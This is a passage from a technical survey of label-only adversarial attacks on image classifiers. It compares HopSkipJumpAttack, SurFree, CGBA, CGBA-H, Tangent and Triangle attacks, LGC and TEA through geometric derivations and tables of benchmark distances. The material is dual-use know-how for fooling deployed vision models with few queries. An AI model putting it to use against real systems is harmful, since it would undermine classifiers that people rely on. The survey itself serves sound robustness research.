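HopSkipJumpAttack's probes are usually much too short for this. At a distance of 80 from the source, a probe is about 0.0005 long and typically moves only a millionth of a unit across the boundary, so a sheet 0.001 thick would look like an ordinary flat boundary and the estimate would be as good as usual.

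The long step is what overshoots. With a cosine of 0.02, the first step of 80 goes about 1.6 past the boundary, well beyond the far side of the sheet. The attacker has to halve it eleven times before the picture lands inside. Eleven queries are cheap beside 100 probes, but the step that remains is only 0.04 long. The round then brings the picture from 80 to about 79.9, when the same estimate would have brought it to about 43 on an unlimited flat region. (All these figures were calculated for this report, with the boundary at distance 1.)

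Nearby corners have a similar effect. A random step of 80 typically moves about 0.2 along the normal of any other face of the region. If several faces are closer than that, the step has roughly an even chance of crossing each one, and the label stays the same only if it crosses none of them. With five such faces at right angles, nearly every step would fail until the attacker had halved the step size enough to stay within the distances to the faces.

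If the picture sits right at a corner, the probes are also less informative, because most of them miss the target region. To estimate the direction into the middle of a corner with k perpendicular faces as accurately as the normal of a flat boundary, the attacker needs about (2^k − 1)/k times as many probes. That factor is 1.5 for two faces, about 6 for five, and about 100 for ten. Subtracting the average answer matters here, because without it five faces would require about 50 times as many probes as a flat boundary. These figures were also calculated for this report.

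Such short probes also require a classifier that accepts very precise colour values. At a distance of 80, a typical probe changes each value by less than a thousandth of a grey level, a change that is lost when the picture is saved as an ordinary image file. Li, Xu and colleagues discuss this problem and build their estimate from the rounded changes.

Rounding makes thin regions much harder to follow. A probe that changes every value by one grey level is about 1.5 long and typically moves 0.004 across the boundary. In a sheet 0.001 thick, only about one probe in ten would get the answer "yes" (calculated for this report). So with ordinary image files, the probes as well as the long steps could overshoot a region that thin.

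Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found some evidence that boundaries are smoother than this. When they lengthened HopSkipJumpAttack's probes by several orders of magnitude on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, its results hardly changed. But they counted any wrong label as a success. Repeating the experiment with a chosen target would test fairly directly how thin target regions are.

### Classifiers with noisy labels

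HopSkipJumpAttack performs poorly against classifiers whose labels vary at random, for example because a defence adds noise to each input. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' untargeted tests on handwritten digits, randomly changing 5% of the labels nearly quadrupled the attack's median distance, and changing 10% made it six times as large.

The binary search is the weak point. After one wrong answer, the search discards the half of the line that contains the boundary and can't return to it. For a handwritten digit, a search takes about 15 queries, so with 5% noise there is a 54% chance of at least one wrong answer. The estimate of the normal is sturdier, because each answer is only one of many. If 5% of the yes/no answers are reversed, about 23% more probes make up for it. (Both figures were calculated for this report, the latter from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula.)

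PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with one that keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary on the line, never ruling out any part completely. The search also estimates how noisy the labels are and how gradually they change, and it queries the point where the label should be most informative. PopSkipJump then uses the estimated noise to work out how many probes it needs for the next estimate of the normal.

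Changing 5% or 10% of labels did not change PopSkipJump's median distance. Repeating each HopSkipJumpAttack query three times and taking a majority vote nearly matched that distance at 5%, but used 2.35 times as many queries. At 10%, the distance with majority voting was about twice as large.

Targeted attacks would suffer from a different kind of error. A wrong label drawn at random from 1,000 classes is almost never the target label, so a false "no" would be far more common than a false "yes". The binary search would still usually end on a picture with the target label, but farther from the source than necessary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not test this case.

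### Targeted and untargeted distances at equal query counts

Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same datasets, using 1,000 test images from each of the smaller datasets and 100 from ImageNet. The table gives HopSkipJumpAttack's median l2 distances against a simple network for handwritten digits and a ResNet for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
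|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Untargeted | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| Handwritten digits | Targeted | 3.26 | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Untargeted | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Targeted | 6.12 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

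On handwritten digits, targeted changes are about 1.3 times as long as untargeted ones at every budget, the same ratio as in the Boundary Attack's long runs. Almost all of that difference seems to come from the target region being farther away. On CIFAR-100, the ratio falls from about 31 at 1,000 queries to 5 at 20,000. Much of the early gap therefore comes from the queries needed to travel from an unrelated starting photograph.

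On the two CIFAR datasets, having more classes again has opposite effects on untargeted and targeted attacks. After 1,000 queries, the untargeted distance is smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, while the targeted distance is more than twice as large.

On ImageNet the ratio is 7 at 1,000 queries, 17 at 5,000 and 13 at 20,000. The targeted changes are still visible after 5,000 queries, when they are typically 25 grey levels per colour value, and they fall to about 7 after 20,000. The l-infinity version has a median distance of 0.091 after 20,000 queries, or 23 grey levels, compared with 0.007 for untargeted attacks. HopSkipJumpAttack still did much better than the older methods. After 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's targeted l2 median was 40.92, and OPT's was even higher.

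These distances can be roughly judged against those expected for a flat boundary. Chen and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reaches a targeted distance of 0.96 on ImageNet. If the boundary were flat and that far away, HopSkipJumpAttack would reach distances of about 17, 7 and 4 after the 5, 16 and 42 rounds worked out above. The measured median distances are larger, at 72, 39 and 11.

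For the untargeted attack, the Boundary Attack's long runs on ResNet-50 suggest a nearest distance of about 0.12. With that value, the same calculation predicts 2.2, 0.9 and 0.5, while the measured medians are 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84. These predictions were calculated for this report and ignore the limits on colour values, which could matter a good deal in the first rounds. The nearest distances also come from different sets of pictures.

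After 1,000 queries, both the targeted and untargeted attacks are about 4.4 times as far from the source as predicted for a flat boundary, so whatever slows the early rounds affects both. By 20,000 queries, the untargeted attack is within a factor of two of the predicted distance, while the targeted attack is still at about three times that distance. The targeted attack could lag because the target region narrows or forms corners near the source. It could also lag because a poor starting photograph leads it into a distant part of the region, as Chen and colleagues suspected.

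## Using the shape of the boundary: planes, arcs and curvature

HopSkipJumpAttack steps out along an estimated normal and returns to the boundary in a straight line. Several later methods instead choose a two-dimensional plane in image space that contains the source image and the current boundary point, and search it for the point of the target region nearest to the source. If the boundary is flat, this point lies on a curve that the attacker can calculate in advance.

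### Why the nearest point lies on a semicircle

Let x be the source, b the current boundary point and L the distance between them. Suppose that within the plane the boundary is a straight line through b, with the target region on the side away from x. The point on this line nearest to x is p, the foot of the perpendicular from x, so the lines from p to x and from p to b meet at a right angle.

In a right-angled triangle, the midpoint of the longest side is equally far from all three corners, because two copies of the triangle make a rectangle, whose diagonals are equal and cross at their midpoints. The longest side here runs from x to b, so p is L/2 from its midpoint and lies on a semicircle whose diameter joins the source to the current boundary point.

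A straight boundary meets the circle in at most two points, here b and p. The arc from b to p lies inside the target region and the arc from p to x lies outside it, so the label changes only once between b and x, and a binary search finds p. A point on the arc at an angle φ from the line xb is L cos φ from the source. Any other point on the arc with the target label is therefore closer to the source than b, even if the boundary is not straight.

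Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) proved these properties in *SurFree* and used them to build an attack. CGBA, the attack discussed earlier for how it chooses among reference photographs, searches the same arc but picks the plane differently.

### How much one plane can save

The nearest point in the plane is usually not the nearest point overall. Let θ be the angle between the boundary's normal and the line from the source to the boundary point. The plane contains that line and a second axis perpendicular to it. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between this second axis and the part of the normal that is perpendicular to the line. The plane then contains a piece of the normal with length √(cos²θ + ρ² sin²θ), and the new distance is

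L′ = L · cos θ / √(cos²θ + ρ² sin²θ).

If ρ is 1, the plane contains the whole normal and the new distance is L cos θ, the shortest possible; if ρ is 0, the distance does not change. The savings in the table are this report's own calculations from the formula, and they assume a flat boundary and no limits on colour values. On an ImageNet picture, 100 probes give a ρ of about 0.02.

| Angle θ | Current distance as a multiple of the shortest | Saving at ρ = 0.02 | Saving at ρ = 0.2 |
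|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 2 | 0.06% | 5.5% |
| 80° | 5.8 | 0.6% | 34% |
| 85° | 11.5 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 89° | 57 | 34% | 91% |

A poor normal therefore quickly becomes less useful as the picture approaches the source. At 60 degrees, an attacker with ρ = 0.02 would need more than a hundred such planes to shorten the distance by 7%.

Searching along an arc adds little to HopSkipJumpAttack when the boundary is flat. In the earlier example, with the boundary at distance 1 and the picture at 80, one step and a straight return brought the picture to a distance of about 43. An arc search with the same estimate would bring it to about 42 (also calculated for this report). If arcs help much in practice, it must be because real boundaries curve or because the newer methods differ in other ways.

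### Random planes or an estimated normal

SurFree uses no queries to estimate a normal. The attacker draws the second axis at random, usually from broad, slowly varying patterns, and makes it perpendicular to the line from the source and to the most recent axes, so that new planes don't repeat old ones. Each plane has two semicircles, one on either side of the line, and the attacker doesn't know which contains p. They test a large angle on one side, then on the other, then smaller angles. As soon as a test returns the target label, they start a binary search. If every angle fails, they drop the plane and begin the next one with smaller angles.

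On a flat boundary, going through every perpendicular axis once leads to the exact nearest point. An ImageNet picture has 150,527 such axes, so real attacks stop long before this guarantee applies.

Maho and colleagues noticed that HopSkipJumpAttack's distance stays the same while the attacker collects probes. They also argued that using fewer probes makes each gain smaller but more frequent, without changing the overall speed. They therefore eliminated the probes.

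The gain formula makes it possible to check this reasoning. Write D for the distance to the nearest point of a flat boundary. Rearranging the formula gives

1/D² − 1/L′² = (1 − ρ²) · (1/D² − 1/L²).

Each plane removes a share ρ² of what remains on this scale. A random axis has an average ρ² of 1/150,527. A normal estimated from 100 probes has a ρ² of about 0.00042, so its plane removes about as much as 64 random planes (calculated for this report). Since ρ² grows almost in proportion to the number of probes, Maho and colleagues are right that splitting the probes into smaller batches loses little accuracy overall.

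But every plane also needs a search. Using an estimated normal takes 120 queries in all, including about 20 for the arc. Random planes would match that only if each took fewer than two queries, which is too few to find the right side and then run a binary search. So on a flat boundary, estimating a normal should be somewhat more efficient than drawing planes at random, provided both methods work in the same space.

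*CGBA* includes a test of this on CIFAR-10, comparing SurFree with the CGBA attack, which estimates normals. Both attacks used all the dimensions of the image, and any wrong label counted as success. After 1,000 queries against a PreActResNet-18, the median l2 distance was 0.428 for SurFree and 0.409 for CGBA. Against a second network, SurFree was slightly ahead, at 0.493 to 0.498. By 10,000 queries, CGBA led on both networks by 7% to 8%. These results are consistent with estimated normals giving a small advantage that takes many queries to show.

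SurFree's main strength is its early speed. In *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, SurFree outperformed QEBA and GeoDA (an untargeted attack that assumes a flat boundary), most clearly within the first 750 queries. Maho and colleagues count any wrong label as success. They mention starting from a picture of the target class, and the arc search would work the same way for a chosen label, but the later comparisons test SurFree only in untargeted attacks.

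### Tangents

Tangent Attack estimates the boundary's normal as HopSkipJumpAttack does, but takes the long step in a different direction. In *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) consider a half-ball around the current boundary point, on the target side of the boundary. The attacker may move to any point in the half-ball and then return to the boundary in a straight line towards the source.

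On a flat boundary, the further the line from the source turns from b towards the normal, the closer to the source the return ends. A line that still touches the half-ball can turn no further than a tangent, so the best point is where a tangent meets the surface. In many dimensions there are infinitely many tangents. Ma, Guo and colleagues prove that the best one lies in the plane of the normal and the line from the source, and they give a formula that finds it without extra queries. If the tangent point doesn't have the target label, the attacker halves the radius and tries again.

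Tangent Attack's direction differs only slightly from HopSkipJumpAttack's. When the estimate of the normal is poor, it is nearly perpendicular to the line from the source. In that case, a step half as long as the current distance turns the line by 26.6 degrees in HopSkipJumpAttack and by 30 degrees in Tangent Attack. For a step one fifth as long, the angles are 11.3 and 11.5 degrees (calculated for this report). HopSkipJumpAttack's steps shrink from round to round, so the two methods soon do almost the same thing.

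The measured gains are modest too. In targeted attacks on ResNet-101, an ImageNet network, the mean l2 distance after 10,000 queries was 15.4 for Tangent Attack and 16.9 for HopSkipJumpAttack. On Inception-V3, the distances were 25.6 and 30.4. The two attacks were nearly equal on CIFAR-10, and HopSkipJumpAttack did slightly better in untargeted attacks on ResNet-101. Ma, Guo and colleagues always used the next class in the dataset's numbering as the target. ImageNet often lists similar animals next to each other, so these targets were probably easier than random ones.

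### Triangles

*Triangle Attack* (2021) uses the fact that the longer side of a triangle lies opposite the larger angle. The source, the current picture and the next one form a triangle, so the attacker can choose angles that guarantee the next picture is closer to the source than the current one. The attacker draws a random line through the source, which fixes the plane, and then varies the angles to search for a candidate with the right label. The method doesn't require the boundary's normal or assume that the boundary is flat.

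If the angle at the source is α and the angle at the current picture is β, the sine rule gives a new distance from the source of L · sin β / sin(α + β). The semicircle is the special case in which the angle at the new picture is 90 degrees, which gives L cos α. Triangle Attack can therefore reach points on either side of the arc. The new picture is guaranteed to be closer to the source, but the attacker still has to test its label.

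The attack uses only the broad patterns that image compression preserves. This seems to make it progress quickly at first but level off early. In *CGBA*'s untargeted tests on ResNet-50, its median distance after 1,000 queries was 6.26, lower than SurFree's 8.44. After 20,000 queries, its median was still 4.73, while SurFree's had fallen to 0.97. The results for QEBA's subspace suggested that a low-frequency restriction can limit how far the distance falls, but no test here isolates the cause.

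*Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* (2024) states that Triangle Attack has a much higher success rate within 1,000 queries than earlier label-only attacks, including SurFree. In *CGBA*'s tests at that budget, Triangle Attack did better than SurFree on three of four ImageNet networks and worse on the fourth, VGG16. Those tests include no targeted results for Triangle Attack.

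### When a straight line misses the target region

*CGBA* searches along arcs because the boundary can curve. GeoDA finds its next boundary point by moving from the source in a straight line along the estimated normal, which is the best direction if the boundary is flat and the normal is exact. If the target region is narrow, though, the line may miss it. The arc can't miss the region, because it starts at a point the attacker already knows is on the region's edge.

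*CGBA*'s supplement analyzes a region bounded by a parabola whose nearest point is a distance h from the source. In the hardest case, the line from the source is tangent to the region at the current boundary point. If that line makes an angle of more than 45 degrees with the parabola's tangent at its nearest point, a search along the normal finds no point in the region. At exactly 45 degrees, it finds a point 2.83h from the source, no closer than the current boundary point. A search along the arc at the same angle finds a point 1.12h away, which is 60% closer.

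This argument doesn't apply to HopSkipJumpAttack, which steps from the boundary point rather than the source. In the 45-degree case, with an exact normal, a step as long as the current distance puts the picture directly behind the parabola's nearest point. The straight return then ends at exactly h, a better result than the arc gives (calculated for this report).

A second example, invented for this report, shows how four searches perform when the target region is small. Within the plane, the target region is a disc of radius 12. The current boundary point is 40 from the source. The attacker knows the normal at that point exactly, and it makes an angle of 60 degrees with the line from the source. If the boundary were flat, its nearest point would be 20 from the source.

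| Search | What happens | New distance |
|---|---|---|
| From the source along the normal (GeoDA) | The line misses the disc | none |
| Along the arc (CGBA) | The arc leaves the disc at 22° | 37.1 |
| From the boundary point along the normal, then straight back (HopSkipJumpAttack) | A step of 40 overshoots and a step of 20 succeeds | 36.1 |
| To a smaller angle on the arc, then straight back (CGBA-H) | 30° fails and 15° succeeds | 35.3 |
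| Nearest point of the disc | – | 35.2 |

The arc search stops where the arc leaves the disc. By then, the search has turned past the direction in which the disc is closest.

### CGBA-H

CGBA-H is the variant of CGBA for strongly curved boundaries. Both versions estimate a normal to the boundary, using 30 probes in the first round and more in later ones, and take it as the second direction of the plane. The attacker also uses this estimate to choose which of the two semicircles to search, so it doesn't have to try both.

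CGBA first tests points at 45 degrees, 67.5 degrees and so on along the arc until one lacks the target label. It then runs a binary search on the arc between that point and the current boundary point. CGBA-H instead looks for a point that has the target label. It starts at half the angle between the estimated normal and the line from the source, and keeps halving the angle until it finds such a point. The full angle is close to 90 degrees when the estimate is poor. CGBA-H then runs an ordinary binary search from that point straight towards the source.

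The angle found this way isn't quite ideal on a flat boundary, but it is always more than half the ideal angle. That is enough for at least about three quarters of the possible saving (calculated for this report, assuming an estimate at right angles to the line). In exchange, the attacker gets a point inside the region and can use whatever depth the region has in front of that point.

The table gives the median l2 distances that *CGBA* reports for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for the untargeted attacks and 1,000 image pairs for the targeted ones.

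| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Untargeted, 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 17.68 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 2.46 | 1.70 | 63.09 | 16.95 | 7.87 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 1.58 | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| AHA | – | – | – | 56.55 | 11.46 | 8.23 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 17.26 | 5.38 |
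| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 9.47 | 4.03 |

CGBA and CGBA-H perform almost equally well in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks, plain CGBA starts very slowly. The first boundary point, on the line to a random picture of the target class, was about 85 from the source, and 1,000 queries reduced that distance by only about 6. CGBA overtook HopSkipJumpAttack only at around 10,000 queries. CGBA-H led throughout, and its distance of 9.47 after 10,000 queries corresponds to a typical change of about 6 grey levels per colour value.

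These attacks differ in the space they sample as well as the path they follow. CGBA and CGBA-H drew their probes from a low-frequency subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions, while HopSkipJumpAttack and Tangent Attack searched the full space. AHA also used a reduced space, and its distance from the source was close to CGBA-H's at 1,000 queries, about 20% larger at 10,000 and twice as large at 20,000.

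Two other results help to separate the causes. On 100 pairs, CGBA-H reached 9.57 after 10,000 queries with one sixteenth of the dimensions and 11.17 with 56% of them. Even with this much milder restriction, it was well ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack's 17.68, although that figure came from a different set of pairs. On CIFAR-10, where all the attacks used the full space, CGBA-H's targeted median against the PreActResNet-18 was 1.26 after 1,000 queries, compared with 1.77 for HopSkipJumpAttack. By 10,000 queries the medians were nearly equal, at 0.296 and 0.304 respectively.

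The number of probes may explain part of CGBA-H's early lead. HopSkipJumpAttack normally begins with 100 probes for each estimate of the normal. In their own targeted tests, Ma, Guo and colleagues found that Tangent Attack generally did better with fewer initial probes, down to about 30. The flat-boundary calculation also supports using fewer probes while the picture is far away, because taking many rough steps then loses little accuracy and covers the distance sooner. No test changed only the path, so it is unclear how much of CGBA-H's lead comes from the path alone.

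### Are the boundaries of target regions curved?

Researchers disagree about how curved the boundaries of target regions are. Ma, Guo and colleagues also built a version of Tangent Attack for curved boundaries, which replaces the half-ball with a longer, thinner half-ellipsoid. On ImageNet, it usually did slightly better than the original in untargeted attacks and slightly worse in targeted ones. They infer from this that target regions are narrower and more scattered, and that this makes the boundary locally smoother. *CGBA* also describes target regions as narrow but concludes that their boundaries are strongly curved.

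The evidence for smoothness is weak. In targeted attacks after 10,000 queries, the two versions of Tangent Attack differed by 0.1% to 1.4% on the four ImageNet networks, and the curved version did better on one of them. Differences this small could easily come from the random probes. Even if they are real, a narrower target region does not obviously have a smoother boundary.

*CGBA* examined the boundary's shape more directly by tracing it for five untargeted and five targeted examples. For each, the attack estimated a normal from 400 queries, then traced the boundary within the plane by turning from the line towards the normal. The untargeted boundaries were fairly flat over a wide range of angles, while the targeted ones curved sharply around a narrow region. However, ten examples is a small sample, and the traces give little information about the region where a targeted attack ends, because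 they start from the first boundary point, which is still very far from the source.

The later results suggest that curvature matters less as the attack proceeds. On ResNet-50, plain CGBA's targeted distance was 1.9 times that of CGBA-H after 5,000 queries and 1.3 times after 20,000. On CIFAR-10, plain CGBA was very slightly ahead on both networks by 15,000 queries. *CGBA* attributes this to the boundary looking flatter from the source as the picture gets closer. This makes sense if the bends in the boundary stay the same size, because the arc shrinks with the distance and so covers a shorter, straighter piece of the boundary.

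This result fits poorly with the idea that target regions taper towards the source. If a region became thinner in proportion to its distance from the source, the arc would keep leaving it at the same small angle, and plain CGBA should not catch up. But the result doesn't rule out tapering, because CGBA-H's gains also slow down towards the end, which gives any slower method time to close the gap.

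### Arcs in a compressed space

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LGC, an attack that uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a shorter code and the other turns the code back into a picture. The attacker estimates the normal and follows the semicircle in the space of these codes instead of the space of pictures.

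A decoded picture is usually blurred, so LGC decodes both the altered code and the source's own code, adds the difference between the two pictures to the original source image, and submits the result. This cancels most of the decoder's errors. LGC-H does the same with CGBA-H's path.

The method works only if the boundary is smooth enough among the codes for an arc search, and if small successful changes exist among the differences the decoder can produce. The semicircle's guarantee applies only to the distance between codes, and shortening that distance doesn't always make the change to the picture smaller, because the decoder can stretch some directions more than others.

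Khine and colleagues claim that adding differences to the source expands the search from k dimensions, where k is the length of the code, to as many as 2k. But their theorem gives 2k only as an upper limit, and it applies when both pictures in the difference can vary. In an attack on one source image, the source's code is fixed, so the pictures that LGC can reach are a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs, which has at most k dimensions. The good results must therefore have another explanation, such as the cancelled errors or the smoother changes that a decoder makes.

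In targeted tests on 200 pairs of ImageNet pictures, LGC had a median l2 distance of 11.2 on ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries, compared with 18.2 for HopSkipJumpAttack. Khine and colleagues also report that LGC beat CGBA and CGBA-H by a wide margin, but their results for those two attacks don't match the earlier ones. The table compares the medians after 10,000 targeted queries.

| Network | LGC | CGBA-H as tested by Khine and colleagues | CGBA-H in *CGBA* |
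|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.2 | 50.9 | 9.5 |
| VGG16 | 8.8 | 28.7 | 7.8 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 5.6 | 8.5 | 8.8 |

The different test images can hardly explain the gap between 9.5 and 50.9, especially since HopSkipJumpAttack's medians on ResNet-50 nearly agree across the two sets of tests (18.2 and 17.7). Khine and colleagues give the same main settings for CGBA as the original paper and don't discuss the difference. Something probably went wrong when they ran it on the two older networks. By the original figures, LGC is slightly behind CGBA-H on those networks. LGC's lead on the transformer looks real, because the two tests of CGBA-H agree there.

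LGC also did better than LGC-H in these targeted attacks, with medians of 11.2 against 19.8 on ResNet-50 and 5.6 against 8.5 on the transformer. The reverse is true among pictures, where the "H" version is better for a chosen target. This could mean that target regions are wider or flatter among the codes, but Khine and colleagues didn't trace the boundaries there.

A low l2 distance was not the main aim of the LGC paper, which also reports structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns in two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. On ResNet-50, LGC's targeted pictures averaged 0.96 after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.73 for HopSkipJumpAttack's. Against a transformer with adversarial training, LGC's median l2 distance was 11.2, twice as large as against the transformer without it, and CGBA-H's was 13.0.

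LGC starts with more help than the other methods in this section. It needs an autoencoder, which in these tests was trained on ImageNet, as were the target networks. Its first step also sometimes uses more than labels. LGC encodes a picture of the target class, and if the result doesn't get the target label, it adjusts the code for up to 50 steps to lower a cross-entropy loss. This requires a classifier's scores and gradients, but Khine and colleagues don't name the classifier. If it was the network under attack, the runs that used this adjustment were not purely hard-label attacks. If it was another network, LGC had the help of a surrogate model.

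## Using knowledge that the labels do not give

LGC's autoencoder gives the attacker a compact description of how photographs vary, which the labels do not contain. Researchers use the term "prior" for information that narrows the search before the first query.

Priors differ in what the attacker must have. General facts about images, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, require nothing extra. An attacker with a reference image from the target class can also see where that image differs from the source. The most demanding priors need a trained model, usually a surrogate.

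*Guessing Smart* (2018) combines all three in the Biased Boundary Attack, which takes random steps like the Boundary Attack but makes promising directions more likely. The first bias uses Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics, instead of independent noise at every pixel. The second uses a mask to allow larger changes where the current picture differs more from the source. The third steers the steps towards a surrogate's gradient.

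The supplement to the 2019 conference version of *Guessing Smart* shows a targeted run for each combination of these biases. The source is a picture of a snowplow, and the target class is "Chesapeake Bay retriever". The table gives the l2 distances after 15,000 iterations.

| Other biases | Without a surrogate | With a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.10 | 21.73 |
| Smooth noise | 20.40 | 17.89 |
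| Mask | 13.19 | 12.40 |
| Smooth noise and mask | 8.79 | 8.28 |

The mask alone halved the distance, while the surrogate alone reduced it by a fifth. When the attack already used the mask and smooth noise, adding the surrogate reduced the distance by only another 6%. According to the supplement, the mask works especially well here because the starting picture and the source have similar backgrounds. For a second pair of pictures, the surrogate alone lowered the distance from 42.36 to 40.51, or about 4%. Two pairs are too few to rank the priors, but they show that a trained model can help less than a simple comparison of two pictures.

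### Few dimensions for few queries

Smooth noise also lets an attacker describe a change with far fewer numbers. In 2020, researchers used this to apply Bayesian optimisation to label-only attacks with budgets under 1,000 queries. The attacker fits a statistical model to all the answers so far, uses it to predict the result at untested points and the uncertainty of each prediction, and then queries a point that looks either promising or informative. This makes good use of each answer but works badly in thousands of dimensions, where a few hundred results give almost no information about the space between the tested points. The attacker therefore searches only a small set of smooth patterns.

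A targeted attack makes this harder. If every answer so far is "no", the model fitted to those answers is flat, and the attacker can use it only to avoid points already tried. Fewer than 1% of the ImageNet directions that Yuan and colleagues built from non-target pictures reached the target class, so an attacker without a reference could easily use every query without getting a "yes". With a reference, the attacker could model the boundary radius instead of the label, but each measurement would then need a binary search. At 20 queries per search, 1,000 queries allow only 50 measurements (calculated for this report).

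### The Targeted Edge-informed Attack

Swaminathan and Akgün designed their Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) for settings that allow few queries. The attacker needs a reference image from the target class but no trained model. The attacker starts from the reference and blends in the source image, changing the reference's edges less than its smooth areas.

To find the edges, the attacker applies a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the result gives a mask M, with values near 1 along edges and near 0 in smooth areas. If x is the source and x′ the current picture, each step of the first stage is roughly

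x′ ← x′ + a · (1 − M) · (x − x′),

where a is the step size and the multiplication applies to each pixel separately. Suppose a is 0.2, and a pixel has brightness 0.9 in the current picture and 0.4 in the source. In a smooth area with M = 0, the pixel moves to 0.8. On an edge with M = 0.9, it moves only to 0.89. The attacker queries after each step, lengthens the next step by 10% if the target label survives, and ends this stage at the first failure.

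The second stage applies the same kind of blending to square patches. The attacker centres each patch where the current picture and the source differ a lot, and chooses its size at random. The change fades towards the patch's border so that it doesn't create new edges. The attacker can calculate the new distance without a query, and submits the picture only if the change would shorten the distance by more than 0.1%. After 25 failed attempts in a row, the attacker uses CGBA-H to refine the picture.

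Swaminathan and Akgün tested TEA on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet validation images against four networks. TEA needed 251 queries on average across the networks to reduce the distance between the two images by 60%, while AHA, the next fastest, needed 845. The table shows the median l2 distances at the average point where the attack switches from TEA to CGBA-H.

| Network | Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | CGBA | CGBA-H | AHA | TEA |
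|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 602 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 66.8 | 61.2 | 45.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 592 | 87.1 | 80.3 | 64.5 | 61.1 | 45.1 |
| VGG16 | 588 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 62.1 | 47.5 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 554 | 79.6 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 44.5 | 43.4 |

TEA has a large lead on the first three networks. AHA nearly matches it on the transformer, but AHA's figure there is doubtful because Swaminathan and Akgün elsewhere give it a median of 49.5 on the same network after 1,000 queries, which is worse than its median after 554.

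A 60% reduction still leaves a heavily altered picture. The ResNet-50 medians fit the headline figures for both TEA and AHA if the two photographs start at a distance of about 140. After 251 queries, the picture would then be about 56 from the source, a typical change of 37 grey levels per colour value (calculated for this report). TEA therefore gives the attacker a better position to continue from, but the picture would not yet pass for the source.

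### Is local geometry wasted early on?

Swaminathan and Akgün argue that the target region is wide at the start of an attack, so an attacker learns little from studying the boundary near one picture. Methods that estimate the boundary's normal use many queries around a single point when they could be moving. Once the region narrows, large blending steps lose the target label, and estimating the local geometry becomes worth the queries it takes.

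The results support the advice to move first. On ResNet-50, TEA shortened the median distance by 27.6 between the 100th and the 602nd query, while AHA shortened it by 19.3, CGBA-H by 16.3 and HopSkipJumpAttack by 5.6. HopSkipJumpAttack may have done unusually badly in these tests, since its median distance after 1,000 queries was 86.8, against 64.3 in *CGBA*'s tests on the same type of network. But the medians for AHA and CGBA-H after 1,000 queries are close to those in *CGBA*, so TEA's lead over the strongest of the other attacks doesn't seem to come from a faulty comparison.

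The width of the region is a less convincing explanation. HopSkipJumpAttack and CGBA-H move to the boundary before they estimate a normal. Their early estimates are poor mainly because ImageNet images have so many dimensions, a problem that would remain however wide the region was.

The switch from TEA to CGBA-H seems to come at about the right time. TEA gained 1.2 in its last hundred queries on ResNet-50, and CGBA-H then gained about 1.1 per hundred up to the 1,000th query (calculated for this report from the medians). Switching much later would probably waste queries, because TEA's progress was still slowing.

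### Do the edges matter?

TEA's use of edges may not be why it beats the other attacks. It also takes large steps straight towards the source, treats different parts of the picture separately, and works first where the two pictures differ most. The other attacks in the comparison do none of this in patches, so the results can't show which feature is responsible.

Plain blending, which uses no knowledge of edges, already removes much of the distance between the two pictures. HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance on ResNet-50 was 92.8 after 100 queries, and most of the reduction probably came from its first binary search along the straight line between the pictures. If the pictures start 140 apart, this search removes about a third of the distance. In the one pair that Swaminathan and Akgün illustrate, TEA's first stage removed about 20% of the distance in 15 queries. That pair may be untypical,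 but it gives no reason to think that protecting edges makes the first stage better than an ordinary binary search.

The patches could explain much of the rest. As an invented example, suppose the classifier recognises a dalmatian by its head, which accounts for 20% of the squared difference between the pictures. The head can be blended only 30% of the way to the source before the label changes, while the background can change completely. A straight blend has to stop at 30% everywhere, leaving 70% of the original distance. An attacker who treats the parts separately can replace the whole background and blend the head by 30%, leaving 31%. This gain does not require an edge mask. The mask in the Biased Boundary Attack, which also concentrates changes where the pictures differ, halved the distance in the snowplow example without using edges.

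Swaminathan and Akgün give some reason to expect edges to help. The early layers of image networks respond to edges in particular orientations, and shapes remain useful for classification when textures are suppressed. But the paper they cite for the second point, by Geirhos and colleagues, is titled *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. If the networks under attack rely mainly on texture, an edge mask might still help, but for a different reason from the one proposed, which is that a Sobel filter also picks up fine patterns such as fur.

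Protecting edges also limits how close the attack can get to the source, because protected pixels don't move toward it. If a mask fully protected pixels that held 16% of the squared difference, the attack could never shorten the distance by more than 60%, however many queries it used (calculated for this report). TEA's mask is softer than this, but the same effect could be one reason its progress levels off.

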